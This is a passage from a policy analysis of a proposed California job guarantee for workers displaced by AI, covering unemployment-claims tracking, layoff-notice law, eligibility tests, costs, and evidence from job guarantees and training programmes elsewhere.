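California has a monthly tracker of unemployment insurance claims that doesn't depend on employers' explanations. The state's Employment Development Department, which runs unemployment insurance, and the California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, began publishing it in June 2026. Newsom's May order on AI and work had called for the tracker.

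People who claim unemployment benefits pick their last occupation from a list, and the tracker's researchers score that occupation for its exposure to AI. One version of the score estimates how many of the occupation's tasks a language model could help someone do in half the time or less. The other uses records of what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Occupations in the top quarter of scores, including customer service representatives and software developers, count as highly exposed. Nursing assistants and heavy truck drivers are in the bottom quarter.

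*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19, but the increase was not statistically significant.

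Hyman and colleagues did find increases within some groups. Among people with bachelor's degrees, monthly claims from highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from such occupations also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area. The peak came in mid-2023, when technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, and few employers could have replaced many graduates with that year's chatbots. But they point out that the pandemic is a weaker explanation for claims still being high in 2025 and 2026.

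To check whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs, the researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Their former staff had been filing around 100 claims a week, and that number jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people in highly exposed jobs. About 58% of those laid off filed a claim within ten weeks, so the tracker can detect a large AI layoff but misses many of the people affected.

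Later updates have shown similar results. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports that, on the first measure, claims from highly exposed occupations averaged about 49,800 a month in the three months to October 2026, down 1.3% from the month before. Every monthly change since July has stayed within the recent range. In Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026), Ben Hyman called the findings "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response".

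These data mostly leave out the graduate and the translator. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* lists self-employed people, and young people who haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, among the groups the tracker misses. Its exposure scores also measure what language models can do, so a taxi driver who loses work to driverless cars would probably not count as highly exposed.

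Studies of hiring are more relevant to the graduate's case. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by more than a tenth relative to that of their peers in other occupations. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, also in 2025, found that companies adopting AI reduced their junior staff mainly by hiring fewer people. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no general rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some sign that employers had slowed hiring of young workers. A Danish study that Hyman and colleagues cite found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI.

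This evidence suggests that AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026 but had probably made it harder for some young people to start a career. The national unemployment rate was 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). If the harm is greatest in hiring, a guarantee limited to people who have lost jobs would miss much of it.

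### The 12% figure

The May plan from Tom Steyer's campaign cites an MIT study as finding that current AI models "could already replace 12 percent of the US workforce", and links to a CNBC news story about the study. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), the study by Ayush Chopra and colleagues, did not measure how much of the workforce AI could replace.

Chopra and colleagues simulated 151 million American workers, broke their occupations down into more than 32,000 skills, and compared those skills with what existing AI tools could do. The skills that AI could perform accounted for 11.7% of the value of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. The researchers described this as technical exposure and said it did not predict how many people would lose their jobs, or when.

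Suppose an accountant earns $80,000, and a quarter of that pay is for skills that an AI tool has. She adds $20,000 to the exposed total, but her employer still needs someone to do the other three-quarters of the job. If 11.7% of every worker's pay in the country were exposed in this way, the index would still be 11.7%, even though AI could not fully replace any of them. Exposure can lead to layoffs, since an employer with eight accountants like her might keep only six, but the index doesn't measure that decision.

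The claim would be accurate if it said that AI tools in 2025 could perform skills worth about 12% of US wages. That share is probably higher now because AI has improved a great deal since then, but it still shouldn't be used as a count of people who might need a guaranteed job. In a Californian labour force of nearly 20 million, the plan's wording implies more than two million replaceable workers, about 80 times the 28,000 layoffs estimated above.

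### What happened when Washington tried to prove the cause

The United States has long offered some aid only to workers who lost their jobs for a particular reason. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for people who lost work to imports. It offered retraining, longer income support while they trained, and help with the cost of looking for work or moving.

Workers applied in two stages. First, a group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency filed a petition with the US Department of Labor. An investigator asked the employer for sales and production figures and often surveyed its customers to see whether they had switched to imports. If the department approved the petition, it covered everyone the employer laid off from that part of the business within a set period, usually from a year before the petition to two years after the decision. Each worker then applied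 to the state for benefits.

The wording of the test determined how many people got help. Under the 1962 law, workers had to show that tariff cuts were the major cause of a rise in imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their layoffs. No group of workers qualified until 1969. In 1974 Congress changed the test so that imports only had to be an important cause, even if another cause mattered more. By 1980 the programme was paying about half a million people, many of them car workers, and Congress cut it back the following year. A legislature that wrote "caused by AI" into a job guarantee could likewise cover far fewer or far more people than it intended.

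Investigators were also too slow for people who had rent to pay and couldn't wait months to find out whether they were eligible. The law eventually gave investigators 40 days to decide on a petition, but they often took longer, particularly after Congress opened the programme to service workers in 2009 and the number of petitions rose sharply.

Many workers never used the trade assistance programme. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the parts of the country most exposed to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. For every extra dollar that trade assistance paid out in those places, federal disability insurance paid out more than thirty. People who lost work to imports relied on public money, but mostly through programmes that didn't require proof of why they had lost their jobs.

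The results for those who did take part are disputed. The research firm Mathematica found in a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department that participants were still earning less than similar laid-off workers four years after losing their jobs. But people with poor prospects may have been more likely to enrol, which would make the programme look worse than it was. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) avoided much of this problem by comparing workers whose petitions were assigned, more or less at random, to investigators with higher or lower approval rates. Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. The 2018 study has the stronger design, and its results suggest that retraining can help displaced workers for a while.

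Congress let the programme lapse on 1 July 2022. People already approved could keep their benefits, but the department stopped accepting new petitions from workers who had lost jobs to imports.

Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder in some ways than proving that imports did. Customs officials count imports, and an investigator can ask a factory's customers what they now buy instead. When a company replaces staff with AI, the change happens inside the company. Token invoices would help with the support agent, since an investigator could check whether her employer bought more tokens as the chat team shrank. They wouldn't help with the engineer, whose employer might have spent the money on chips.

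People can also lose their jobs to AI at companies that don't use it. Suppose a call centre closes because a rival with chatbots undercuts its prices. Its staff have lost their jobs to AI, just as the support agent has, but an investigator would find no AI at their employer. Trade assistance covered some suppliers of factories hurt by imports, but each such extension meant investigators had to prove another causal link.

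### California's new layoff notices

A state can also make employers report the cause of layoffs. California's layoff-notice law, Cal/WARN, applies to workplaces that have had at least 75 employees in the past year. An employer must give 60 days' written notice to the workers, local officials and the Employment Development Department before laying off 50 or more employees within 30 days, closing the site or moving it at least 100 miles. An employer that doesn't give this notice can owe the workers up to 60 days' back pay, plus a penalty of up to $500 a day.

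In 2026 state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes proposed adding AI to that system in SB 951, a bill that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored and the Chamber of Commerce opposed. An early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), required 90 days' notice when automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. It also let displaced workers at larger employers bid first for other positions. By June the bill was much narrower, requiring 60 days' notice of layoffs of 50 or more workers. It still covered independent contractors, and it would have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

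Newsom signed a narrower bill on 30 September. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it applies when an employer already has to give notice of layoffs and AI or other job-replacing automation caused them "in whole or in substantial part". The notice must state how many layoffs are substantially due to automation, in which occupations and places, which tasks the technology will take over, and what type of system it is. It must also carry the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. Every quarter, the department will publish a summary of the notices and a statewide count.

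Lawmakers dropped the protection for contractors and the right to bid for other jobs. They replaced the notice about hiring with a request that the department report on AI and hiring by January 2028. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), lawmakers did not change the size thresholds, the 60-day period or the penalties.

Under a California job guarantee, the support agent could use her notice as proof if she worked at a large enough site and lost her job along with at least 49 colleagues. An employer could avoid the law by laying off 49 people at a time, more than 30 days apart. The engineer probably wouldn't qualify, because no AI system replaced his position. The graduate and the translator would have no notice to show.

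The guarantee would also change what employers write in layoff notices. Under SB 951 alone, a company gains nothing by blaming AI and might attract bad publicity, so California could well repeat New York's experience. But if the notice entitled each worker to a well-paid public job, a company could help its departing staff by blaming AI. It would pay nothing extra for doing so, since Steyer's tax fell on tokens, not layoffs. Unions would press for the label in every negotiation over layoffs. A charge on AI layoffs, like the one proposed in New Jersey, would discourage employers from exaggerating, but also from reporting real cases. Either way, someone independent would have to check the notices.

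### The agency that might have decided

Tom Steyer's campaign did not assign any office to decide who qualified for a job or to hear appeals from people who were turned down. The obvious candidate was the AI Worker Protection Administration, which was to run the plan's job investments and protect workers.

Steyer wrote that "as Governor, I will create" the agency, and a California governor can do part of this without a bill. Under the state's reorganisation law, the governor sends a plan to the Little Hoover Commission, an independent oversight body, and then to the Legislature. The plan takes effect after 60 days unless a majority of either house rejects it. Governor Gray Davis created the present Labor and Workforce Development Agency this way in 2002.

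A reorganisation can move existing powers, but it can't give an agency functions that no part of the executive branch already has. Steyer could have put the layoff notices and the claims data under a new agency in his first year. He would have needed a law or a ballot measure to let that agency grant people a right to a job or write new kinds of rules for employers. The token tax measure could have included these powers, much as voters created the state's privacy regulator through Proposition 24 in 2020.

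The new agency would have joined several that already do parts of its work:

| Steyer's task for the agency | Who already does some of it |
|---|---|
| Administer investments in jobs | The Employment Development Department promotes job creation and manages federal training programmes |
| Protect workers' rights | The Labor Commissioner enforces wage and other labour laws |
| Prevent the misuse of AI at work | The Civil Rights Department enforces rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools |
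| Ensure human oversight of AI | The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates automated decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal |

California's civil rights rules on automated systems took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep records from those systems for four years. Starting in January 2027, the state's privacy rules require many businesses to tell people when they use automated technology to make important decisions about them, and in some cases to let them opt out. A company that uses AI to choose whom to lay off could have had to answer to the civil rights and privacy regulators, the Labor Commissioner and Steyer's agency for the same decision.

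A single agency is a reasonable idea, because a worker who suspects that software got her fired may not know which regulator to approach. But Steyer would have had to transfer powers from the existing regulators, and he proposed only to add a new one. Letting the agency decide who is eligible would also have created a conflict of interest, because an office that runs the job budget can stay within it by reading "impacted by AI" more strictly.

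The Employment Development Department was better placed to rule on claims because it has the layoff notices, unemployment claims and wage records, and already decides whether people lost their jobs through no fault of their own. It is less equipped to judge claims from people like the translator, whose income doesn't appear in employers' records. In 2020 a federal emergency programme let self-employed people claim benefits with little proof. California later estimated that it had lost about $20 billion to unemployment fraud during the pandemic, most of it through that programme.

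### Dropping the question of cause

California could instead have offered the guarantee to every unemployed person who wanted a job, as most advocates of a job guarantee propose. Nobody would have to show what caused a layoff, and employers would have no reason to distort their explanations. It would also be fairer, because two support agents who lose the same kind of job in the same week need work equally badly, even if a chatbot replaced one and the other's employer went bankrupt.

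The main argument for testing whether AI caused a job loss is that it limits the program's cost. California had about 1.1 million unemployed people in 2025. Employing all of them at $25 an hour would cost about $57 billion a year in wages. Many would find something better within a few weeks and never apply, but people outside the labour force or in worse jobs might. Without a test, the program could therefore still cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

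Requiring proof that AI caused a job loss also makes the tax easier to defend. Voters may accept that companies using AI should compensate the people who lose from it, but those companies could fairly ask why they should pay for a job lost to a drought or a bad manager. This is a good argument for a special tax, but officials don't have to trace the cause of each layoff to justify one. California could tax AI because it expects AI to raise unemployment, and then help anyone who is out of work.

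One way to limit the numbers without investigating each case is to use the tracker's list of highly exposed occupations, which would be quick to check. But 27.8% of claims came from those occupations even before the pandemic, when AI was replacing hardly anyone. Even if AI caused the whole increase to 30.3%, it would account for only about one in twelve of the claims that qualified. The list would also exclude a nursing assistant whose hospital closed because of AI-driven competition.

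The other way is to offer a job to anyone who has looked for work for six months. In 2025, about a quarter of unemployed Americans had been out of work for longer than that. The same share in California would be about 275,000 people, and employing them would cost about $14 billion a year in wages.

| Case | Layoff notice under SB 951 | Petition, as for imports | Highly exposed occupation | Six months without work |
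|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Yes, in a large enough layoff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Probably not | Depends on the wording | Yes | Yes |
| Graduate | No | No | No previous occupation | Yes |
| Translator | No | No | Yes, if the state accepts self-employment | Only once all her clients have gone |

A waiting period is the most workable of these rules. It is the only one that clearly covers the graduate, and an official could apply it by checking when someone registered as looking for work. The translator would still be a difficult case, because freelancers tend to lose income gradually and she might have half her clients left after a year. The rule would also be hard on people with no savings, who would need cash support during the six-month wait.

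At the lowest rate estimated earlier, however, Steyer's token tax would have covered only about 1% of the $14 billion. Even employing just the 28,000 Californians whose employers may have blamed AI in 2026 would have cost about $1.5 billion in wages, roughly ten times the revenue. Under any of these rules, the state would have had to raise the tax, find other money or turn eligible people away.

The data on AI and jobs would be more useful for setting the programme's size than for judging individual claims. The tracker could show that claims from engineers had doubled across the state, though not why any one engineer lost his job. The Legislature could respond by shortening the wait or releasing more money, much as Casar's federal bill would raise its tax when unemployment rises.

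## The guaranteed jobs

Suppose California had settled who qualifies, and that included a 52-year-old claims processor who had always worked in offices and had lost her $62,000-a-year job at an insurer in Fresno. Steyer's plan did not say who would employ her or how long she would have to train.

### Who would hire her

A governor directly employs few of the people who do this work. The table gives the usual employers in California and typical training times.

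| Field | Usual employer | Training | Licence or certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Utilities and their contractors | Three to four years for a line worker, about five for an electrician, both paid | State certification for most electricians; usually a commercial driving licence for line workers |
| Clean energy | Private installers | Weeks or months for a solar installer | The firm needs one, the installer usually doesn't |
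| Housing | Private builders | Weeks for a labourer, about four years for a carpenter | The firm needs one, the worker usually doesn't |
| Wildfire reduction | The state fire agency, local fire districts, tree contractors | Days or weeks to clear brush, about 18 months to trim trees near power lines | None for clearing brush |
| Parks | Cities, counties and the state parks department | Days or weeks for maintenance | None |
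| Health care | Hospitals, nursing homes, home care agencies | A day for a home care aide, 160 hours for a nursing assistant, at least two years for a registered nurse | Registration for agency aides, a certificate for assistants, a licence for nurses |
| Social services | Counties and charities | Months on the job for a benefits caseworker, a master's degree and supervised practice for a clinical social worker | None for the caseworker, a licence for the clinician |
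| Education | School districts | Little for a classroom aide, one to two years after a degree for a teacher | None for the aide, a credential for the teacher |

The jobs she could start within weeks are mostly the worst paid. Many home care aides earn little more than California's minimum wage, which was $16.90 an hour in 2026. Nurses and electricians earn far more, but she would be in her mid or late fifties when she qualified. Apprentices earn a wage from the first day, but contractors hire them only when there is enough work, and popular programmes turn many applicants away. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) recommends recruiting millions of people into skilled nursing and the building trades, which have been short of staff for years, and warns against underestimating what that would take.

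The California Conservation Corps, a state agency that Governor Jerry Brown founded in 1976, is designed for beginners. It hires people aged 18 to 25 to clear brush, maintain trails and help at fires. A larger corps could take on graduates who can't find a first job, but its age limit excludes older displaced workers, such as a mid-career claims processor.

### From layoff to first wage

Under the placement scheme Steyer described to KQED, a hospital group might tell a Fresno community college that it will need 30 licensed vocational nurses, who do basic nursing under a registered nurse's supervision. Suppose the claims processor loses her job in March and applies. The college tests her reading and maths, checks her background and gives her a place in August. She studies full time for a year, passes the state exam that autumn and receives her first wage in November, 20 months after losing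 her job. Unemployment payments normally last 26 weeks, so she would need other income for more than a year.

A nursing assistant's course would get her into work within a few months, but the job would pay about $45,000 a year, $17,000 less than she used to earn. With either course, her guarantee would depend on the hospital keeping its commitment. If the hospital froze hiring while she was studying, or she failed the exam, she would be looking for work again.

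If the state acted as employer of last resort, she would register at a public job centre and show that she qualified. If California required six months of unemployment first, she could start preparing in September and begin work in November, eight months after her layoff. Without the wait, she might start work in May or June. An official might place her in a county office that helps older people apply for benefits, or have her schedule inspections for a housing programme.

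The state would struggle to hire displaced workers itself. California's constitution requires it to fill permanent civil service posts by competitive examination and limits temporary appointments to nine months in any twelve. Steyer could have asked voters for an exemption in the token tax measure, or paid other bodies to do the hiring. Rep. Greg Casar's federal bill takes the second approach. According to his office, it would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions.

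Deciding what work to give her is harder. She is good at checking forms against rules, but her insurer gave that work to AI, and a county office can buy the same software. The state could pay her to do by hand what a computer does more cheaply, or train her for something else. If it trained her, public hiring would still need much of the training system that the placement scheme relies on.

### What 100,000 jobs would cost

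A full-time job at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year. Health insurance, pension contributions and payroll taxes could raise the cost to about $80,000, in which case 100,000 jobs would cost $8 billion a year.

At the lowest rate estimated earlier, the token tax would raise $140 million, enough for 1,750 of these jobs. Even the rate that doubled the price of tokens would raise at most $4.7 billion, enough for fewer than 59,000. If the state relied on a fund that paid out 4% a year, the fund would need $200 billion, more than twice the size of Alaska's.

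The $8 billion covers only the workers. One supervisor for every ten workers, at $110,000 each, would add $1.1 billion. The cost of materials would depend on the work, since a carer needs little equipment but a builder needs timber, concrete and machines. India's rural job guarantee allowed up to 40% of project spending to go on materials. Under the same limit, materials could add as much as $5.3 billion in California.

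The state would get some of this back, because workers pay taxes and those insured through their jobs don't need public insurance. But much of the saving would go to the federal government, which collects most of the income tax and all of the Social Security contributions. Many of the jobs Steyer listed could also be funded from other sources, since utilities charge customers for grid work and hospitals bill insurers. The state would still need to pay the full cost of jobs for people those employers rejected.

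Steyer also planned to "earmark" the tax revenue, and an earmark limits a programme in a way that a guarantee can't:

earmark: number of jobs = budget ÷ cost per job

guarantee: budget = number of applicants × cost per job

California could fund 12,500 jobs with an earmark of $1 billion. If 20,000 people applied, it would turn 7,500 away. Under a guarantee, it would have to hire all 20,000 and find another $600 million. If a recession then tripled the number of applicants, the total cost would rise to $4.8 billion while tax revenue was falling.

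India's 2005 job guarantee law entitled every rural household to 100 days of unskilled manual work a year. If officials did not provide work within 15 days of an application, the state government owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. The central government paid all the wages of unskilled workers, however large the bill became. But the economists Puja Dutta, Rinku Murgai, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle found that in 2009–10 about 44% of the households that wanted work under the scheme did not get any.

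In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law. The new one raises the entitlement to 125 days, though officials may suspend the work for up to 60 days a year so that farmers can find labour at sowing and harvest. The central government now decides each state's allocation in advance, and most states must pay 40% of the cost within that allocation and everything above it. A California guarantee paid for by an earmark would have much the same weakness, because the jobs could cost more than the earmark raises and no larger government would cover the rest.

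### What guarantees have achieved

The best evidence on job guarantees in a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town that includes the former factory settlement of Marienthal. In the 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal after its factory closed and described how unemployment had damaged people's lives. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for a year, and people who had been unemployed for nine months could also join.

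Participants first had about eight weeks of individual preparation. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a social enterprise that carried out projects for the town. The employment service adapted the jobs to each person's needs and paid at least the minimum wage set by collective bargaining. Participation was voluntary, and nobody who completed the preparation turned down a job.

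Kasy and Lehner evaluated the scheme, which ran until March 2024, in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They also compared the whole town with a weighted average of similar towns, and the participants with unemployed people elsewhere.

The early starters had higher incomes and more financial security than those still waiting. They also reported more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose, which supports Steyer's argument that a job gives people more than money. Their physical health barely changed. The random comparison covers only the first few months of work, but the comparison with other towns suggests that most of the benefits lasted.

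Long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared. If each guaranteed job had replaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment should have risen from 3% to 4.5% of the labour force, but Kasy and Lehner found no such rise. They also checked whether people stopped looking for work when they expected a guaranteed job. The newly unemployed left unemployment faster than those in the comparison towns, which is encouraging for a rule that makes people wait six months.

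Costs are less settled. In seminar slides of the same title, Kasy and Lehner (2023) put the budget at €7.4 million, or €29,841 per participant a year. Oxford Martin School's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2025) includes a forecast that this would cost slightly less than unemployment benefits. The later evaluation found that the employment service's spending rose by 28% at first, and that net costs fell after 18 months as more participants found unsubsidised work. Austria can support unemployed people for years, so it saves a good deal when one of them starts a job. California has less to save because its payments usually stop after six months.

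India's scheme operated on a far larger scale. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform in the state of Andhra Pradesh that paid workers more reliably. The state introduced it first in randomly chosen areas, in an experiment covering 157 subdistricts and about 19 million people. Registered households' earnings rose by 14%, and 86% of the increase in income came from outside the scheme. Because labourers had a dependable alternative, private employers had to pay them more. Private employment also rose, probably because a few large landowners had been holding wages down.

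In 2002, during an economic collapse, Argentina offered unemployed heads of households with children 150 pesos a month, then worth about $45, for 20 hours a week of community work or training. The programme, Jefes y Jefas de Hogar, grew to nearly two million participants within about a year. Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion compared participants with similar applicants who had not yet joined. They found that the programme reduced unemployment and extreme poverty, but drew as many participants from outside the labour force as from people who would otherwise have been unemployed.

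The guarantee could cost California more than an estimate based on the number of unemployed people, because some parents at home and early retirees might also take a good public job. Argentina limited its costs by paying very little and closing registration in May 2002. Steyer's plan would have had neither limit, because he promised good pay and no closing date.

### Training for a particular industry

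Kasy and Lehner note that earlier studies generally found public employment did little for people's later job prospects, while training for particular industries helped. That favours Steyer's placement scheme, at least for people who can return to ordinary work.

American researchers have tested this kind of training in several randomised trials. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg reviewed them in 2022 and found that the programmes raised earnings by an eighth to a third. Participants gained mainly because they moved into better-paid industries rather than because more of them had jobs. The successful programmes screened applicants, trained them for a certificate that employers recognised, and helped with problems such as childcare and transport.

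| Programme | People in the trial | What it offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (New York, Ohio and Oklahoma) | 2,564 | Training for industries such as IT, health care, transport and manufacturing | Earnings about 14% higher in the second year |
| Year Up (several cities) | 2,544, aged 18 to 24 | Six months of training, then a six-month internship | Earnings $7,000 to $8,000 a year higher for several years |
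| Project QUEST (San Antonio) | 410 | Support through community college courses, mostly in health care | Earnings about $5,200 higher in the ninth year |

This is strong evidence by the standards of job training, and the programmes cost much less than public jobs. Year Up spent about $28,000 per person, and employers who took interns covered more than half of that. California could train 100,000 people at that price for a one-time $2.8 billion, while employing them would cost $8 billion a year.

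However, none of these programmes guaranteed a job, and they succeeded partly because they chose whom to admit. WorkAdvance providers screened about five applicants for each one they enrolled. A guarantee also covers the other four, who are the most likely to need it. Several of the courses also prepared people for IT support or office work in finance, where AI has since become much more capable, so a provider repeating the trials in 2027 would have to choose different occupations.

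The participants were mostly low earners, so a modest job was an improvement for them. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied people more like the claims processor, who had lost established jobs in Washington state in the early 1990s and enrolled at community colleges. In their study, which was not a randomised trial, they found that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women, with larger gains from technical and health subjects. If the claims processor would otherwise earn $45,000 in her next job, a 13% gain would bring her to about $51,000, still $11,000 below her old salary.

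### Whom it would suit

Most professionals in jobs exposed to AI would probably not need the state to employ them. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed American workers are in occupations whose workers are generally well placed to cope with a job change. Another 6.1 million, mainly in clerical and administrative work, are not well placed to do so, because they are older, have few savings or narrow skills, or live where there are few other jobs. Women make up 86% of this group. The claims processor belongs to it, and her need for work is closer to that of the Austrian participants than a software engineer's is.

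The engineer would find it hard to call $25 an hour "good-paying". Someone who earned $180,000 would lose more than two-thirds of their income. The guarantee can be defended as a minimum that nobody has to accept, on the grounds that people with good prospects will keep looking. But Steyer presented it as protection for the middle class, and an engineer who became a park keeper would still owe the same mortgage payments.

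Raising the guaranteed wage would create a different problem. Governments in the Gulf states used to offer their citizens secure public jobs with better pay and lighter workloads than private firms did. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that public employees across the Arab world are happier than private ones, but also that many young people in the Gulf stay unemployed while they wait for a public post. At $25 an hour, a guaranteed job would pay much more than home care, so carers would have good reason to want one. If the jobs were open only to people displaced by AI, a former claims processor could earn more than an experienced carer for the same work.

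California has plenty of useful work to offer, such as insulating houses and thinning forests, though critics of job guarantees also expect officials to invent pointless tasks to keep people busy. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* also cites research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men on conservation projects during the Depression. The research found that participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. The most valuable services are often the least suited to a job guarantee, because it has to take people whenever they need work and let them leave when they find something better. Brush clearing can continue with a workforce of changing size, but a nursery that loses half its staff whenever the economy improves will let parents down.

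The guarantee could also threaten existing public employees, because counties facing a deficit would be strongly tempted to fill their posts with guaranteed workers. In the 1970s Congress paid local governments to hire unemployed people under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, and by 1978 the programme supported about 750,000 jobs. Some cities used the money for posts they would have paid for anyway. Estimates of the share of such jobs ranged from about a fifth to nearly all. California could require employers to maintain their current staffing, but in a year of budget cuts auditors would have to guess how many gardeners a city would have kept without the guarantee.

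Unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI have risen sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area, but much of the fire-prone forest is hours away in the Sierra Nevada and the far north. Few people will move their families for a job clearing brush. Work in schools, parks and care exists everywhere, and the Austrian scheme worked partly because its projects were in the town where participants already lived. To keep its promise, the state would therefore need local projects, and could not choose them all by which infrastructure most needs rebuilding.

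### Jobs "AI can't do"

Steyer's March list of jobs that AI can't do included truck and bus drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had been carrying paying passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2023 and in Los Angeles since 2024. It began taking passengers on freeways in both regions in November 2025.

Driverless trucks were further behind in California, mainly because of state rules. When Steyer published his list, the state still barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its roads. But the Department of Motor Vehicles was completing rules that would let companies test heavy trucks, first with a safety driver for 500,000 miles and later without one. In Texas, the company Aurora had been hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driving since spring 2025. Trucking is one of the quickest ways into a decent wage, because a Californian can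 train for a commercial driving licence in a month or two, but the spread of driverless trucks makes it a risky career to recommend to someone who has just lost a job to AI.

Bus drivers are probably safe for longer. They help passengers in wheelchairs, deal with fights and answer questions, so a transit agency that bought self-driving buses might still want an employee on board. That would be a different job, though, and it might pay less.

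Steyer's claim is stronger for care, teaching and skilled trades, but it combines several reasons people might keep these jobs. An electrician rewiring an old house works in cramped, unpredictable spaces where machines still do badly, an advantage that could shrink as robots improve. A teacher is protected partly by what parents want and partly by law. California law defines community college faculty as human, and Illinois has banned using AI in place of college faculty and mental health professionals, according to Brookings. Bills in several other states would protect occupations including commercial truck driving.

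A legislature can therefore reserve work for people whether or not AI can do it. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* argues that it should, at least for work that depends on human relationships, and suggests creating more of these jobs through licences and minimum staffing levels. California already limits how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. Such a rule creates jobs as long as hospitals can afford the staff, and it would have given Steyer a firmer basis for his promise than a forecast about technology.

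Steyer's May list of health care, social services and education is closer to the truth, but whole sectors are too broad. A hospital employs billing clerks as well as nurses, and staff at a county welfare office spend much of their time checking forms. Brookings describes even skilled nursing as a job AI is already transforming. Before sending the claims processor on a year-long course, the state would need to look at the tasks she would do afterward.

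### Pressley's federal guarantee

On 17 September 2026, Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution calling for a federal job guarantee, which she first proposed in 2021. Her proposal, which does not address AI, would give every adult who wants work an enforceable legal right to a job, according to her *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026).

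A summary of the previous version, Ayanna Pressley's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Resolution* (2024), gives many of the details Steyer left out. The Department of Labor would run the programme and send money to local employment offices, which would match people to projects from a "Community Job Bank". Residents would help choose the projects. Workers would get the same health insurance as federal employees, along with retirement benefits, paid leave and help with childcare and transport. They could work full or part time for as long as they needed. Projects would have to create new jobs without displacing public employees.

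Pressley's list of work resembles Steyer's, including care, schools, parks, housing and disaster preparation, but also has libraries, public art and recording American history. Those additions would help longtime office workers, who could start on an archive project without first retraining for a job like nursing.

| | Steyer | Pressley |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Californians "impacted by AI" | All adults, with part-time work for 16- and 17-year-olds |
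| Minimum pay | "Good-paying" | $25 an hour |
| Employer | Not specified | Local public projects |
| Money | Earmarked token tax revenue | Whatever the programme needs, from the US Treasury |

The provision in the last row makes Pressley's proposal a full guarantee. The Treasury would have to provide the money without a yearly vote in Congress, and it can borrow when unemployment rises. If all roughly seven million unemployed Americans took a job at $80,000 a year, the program would cost about $560 billion a year, though many would find other work first. Pressley counts the pressure on low-wage employers to raise pay as a benefit, and the Indian evidence suggests that this pressure is real. In a competitive market, it could also eliminate some private jobs.

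If passed, her resolution would state what the House thinks the government should do, but it would not create a programme. A bill by Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, the *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act* (2026), would start smaller. Local bodies would compete for federal grants to offer a job to anyone in their area who applied, and each grant would last at most three years. A county such as Fresno could use a grant to find out how many people applied and what they were able to do before California promised jobs to the whole state.

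## Unemployment insurance and other cash support

A guaranteed job takes months to reach anyone. If California had made people wait half a year for one, or trained them first, they would have needed income in the meantime. Steyer addressed this in one sentence, promising to expand unemployment insurance. That was a sensible place to start, because unemployment insurance already pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, without requiring proof that AI was the cause. But California's unemployment fund owes the federal government about $22 billion.

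### How California's system works

Employers pay for unemployment insurance through a payroll tax. Rates for 2026 run from 1.5% to 6.2% (Bloomberg Law, *California EDD Issues Updated Information on Contribution, Withholding Rates*, 2025). An employer's rate depends partly on how much the unemployment fund has paid to its former staff. The tax applies only to the first $7,000 a worker earns each year, a limit that has not changed since 1983 (CalMatters, 2025). An employer with a given rate therefore pays the same for an engineer on $180,000 as for a cleaner on $36,000. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2024) put the average tax at about $250 per worker a year.

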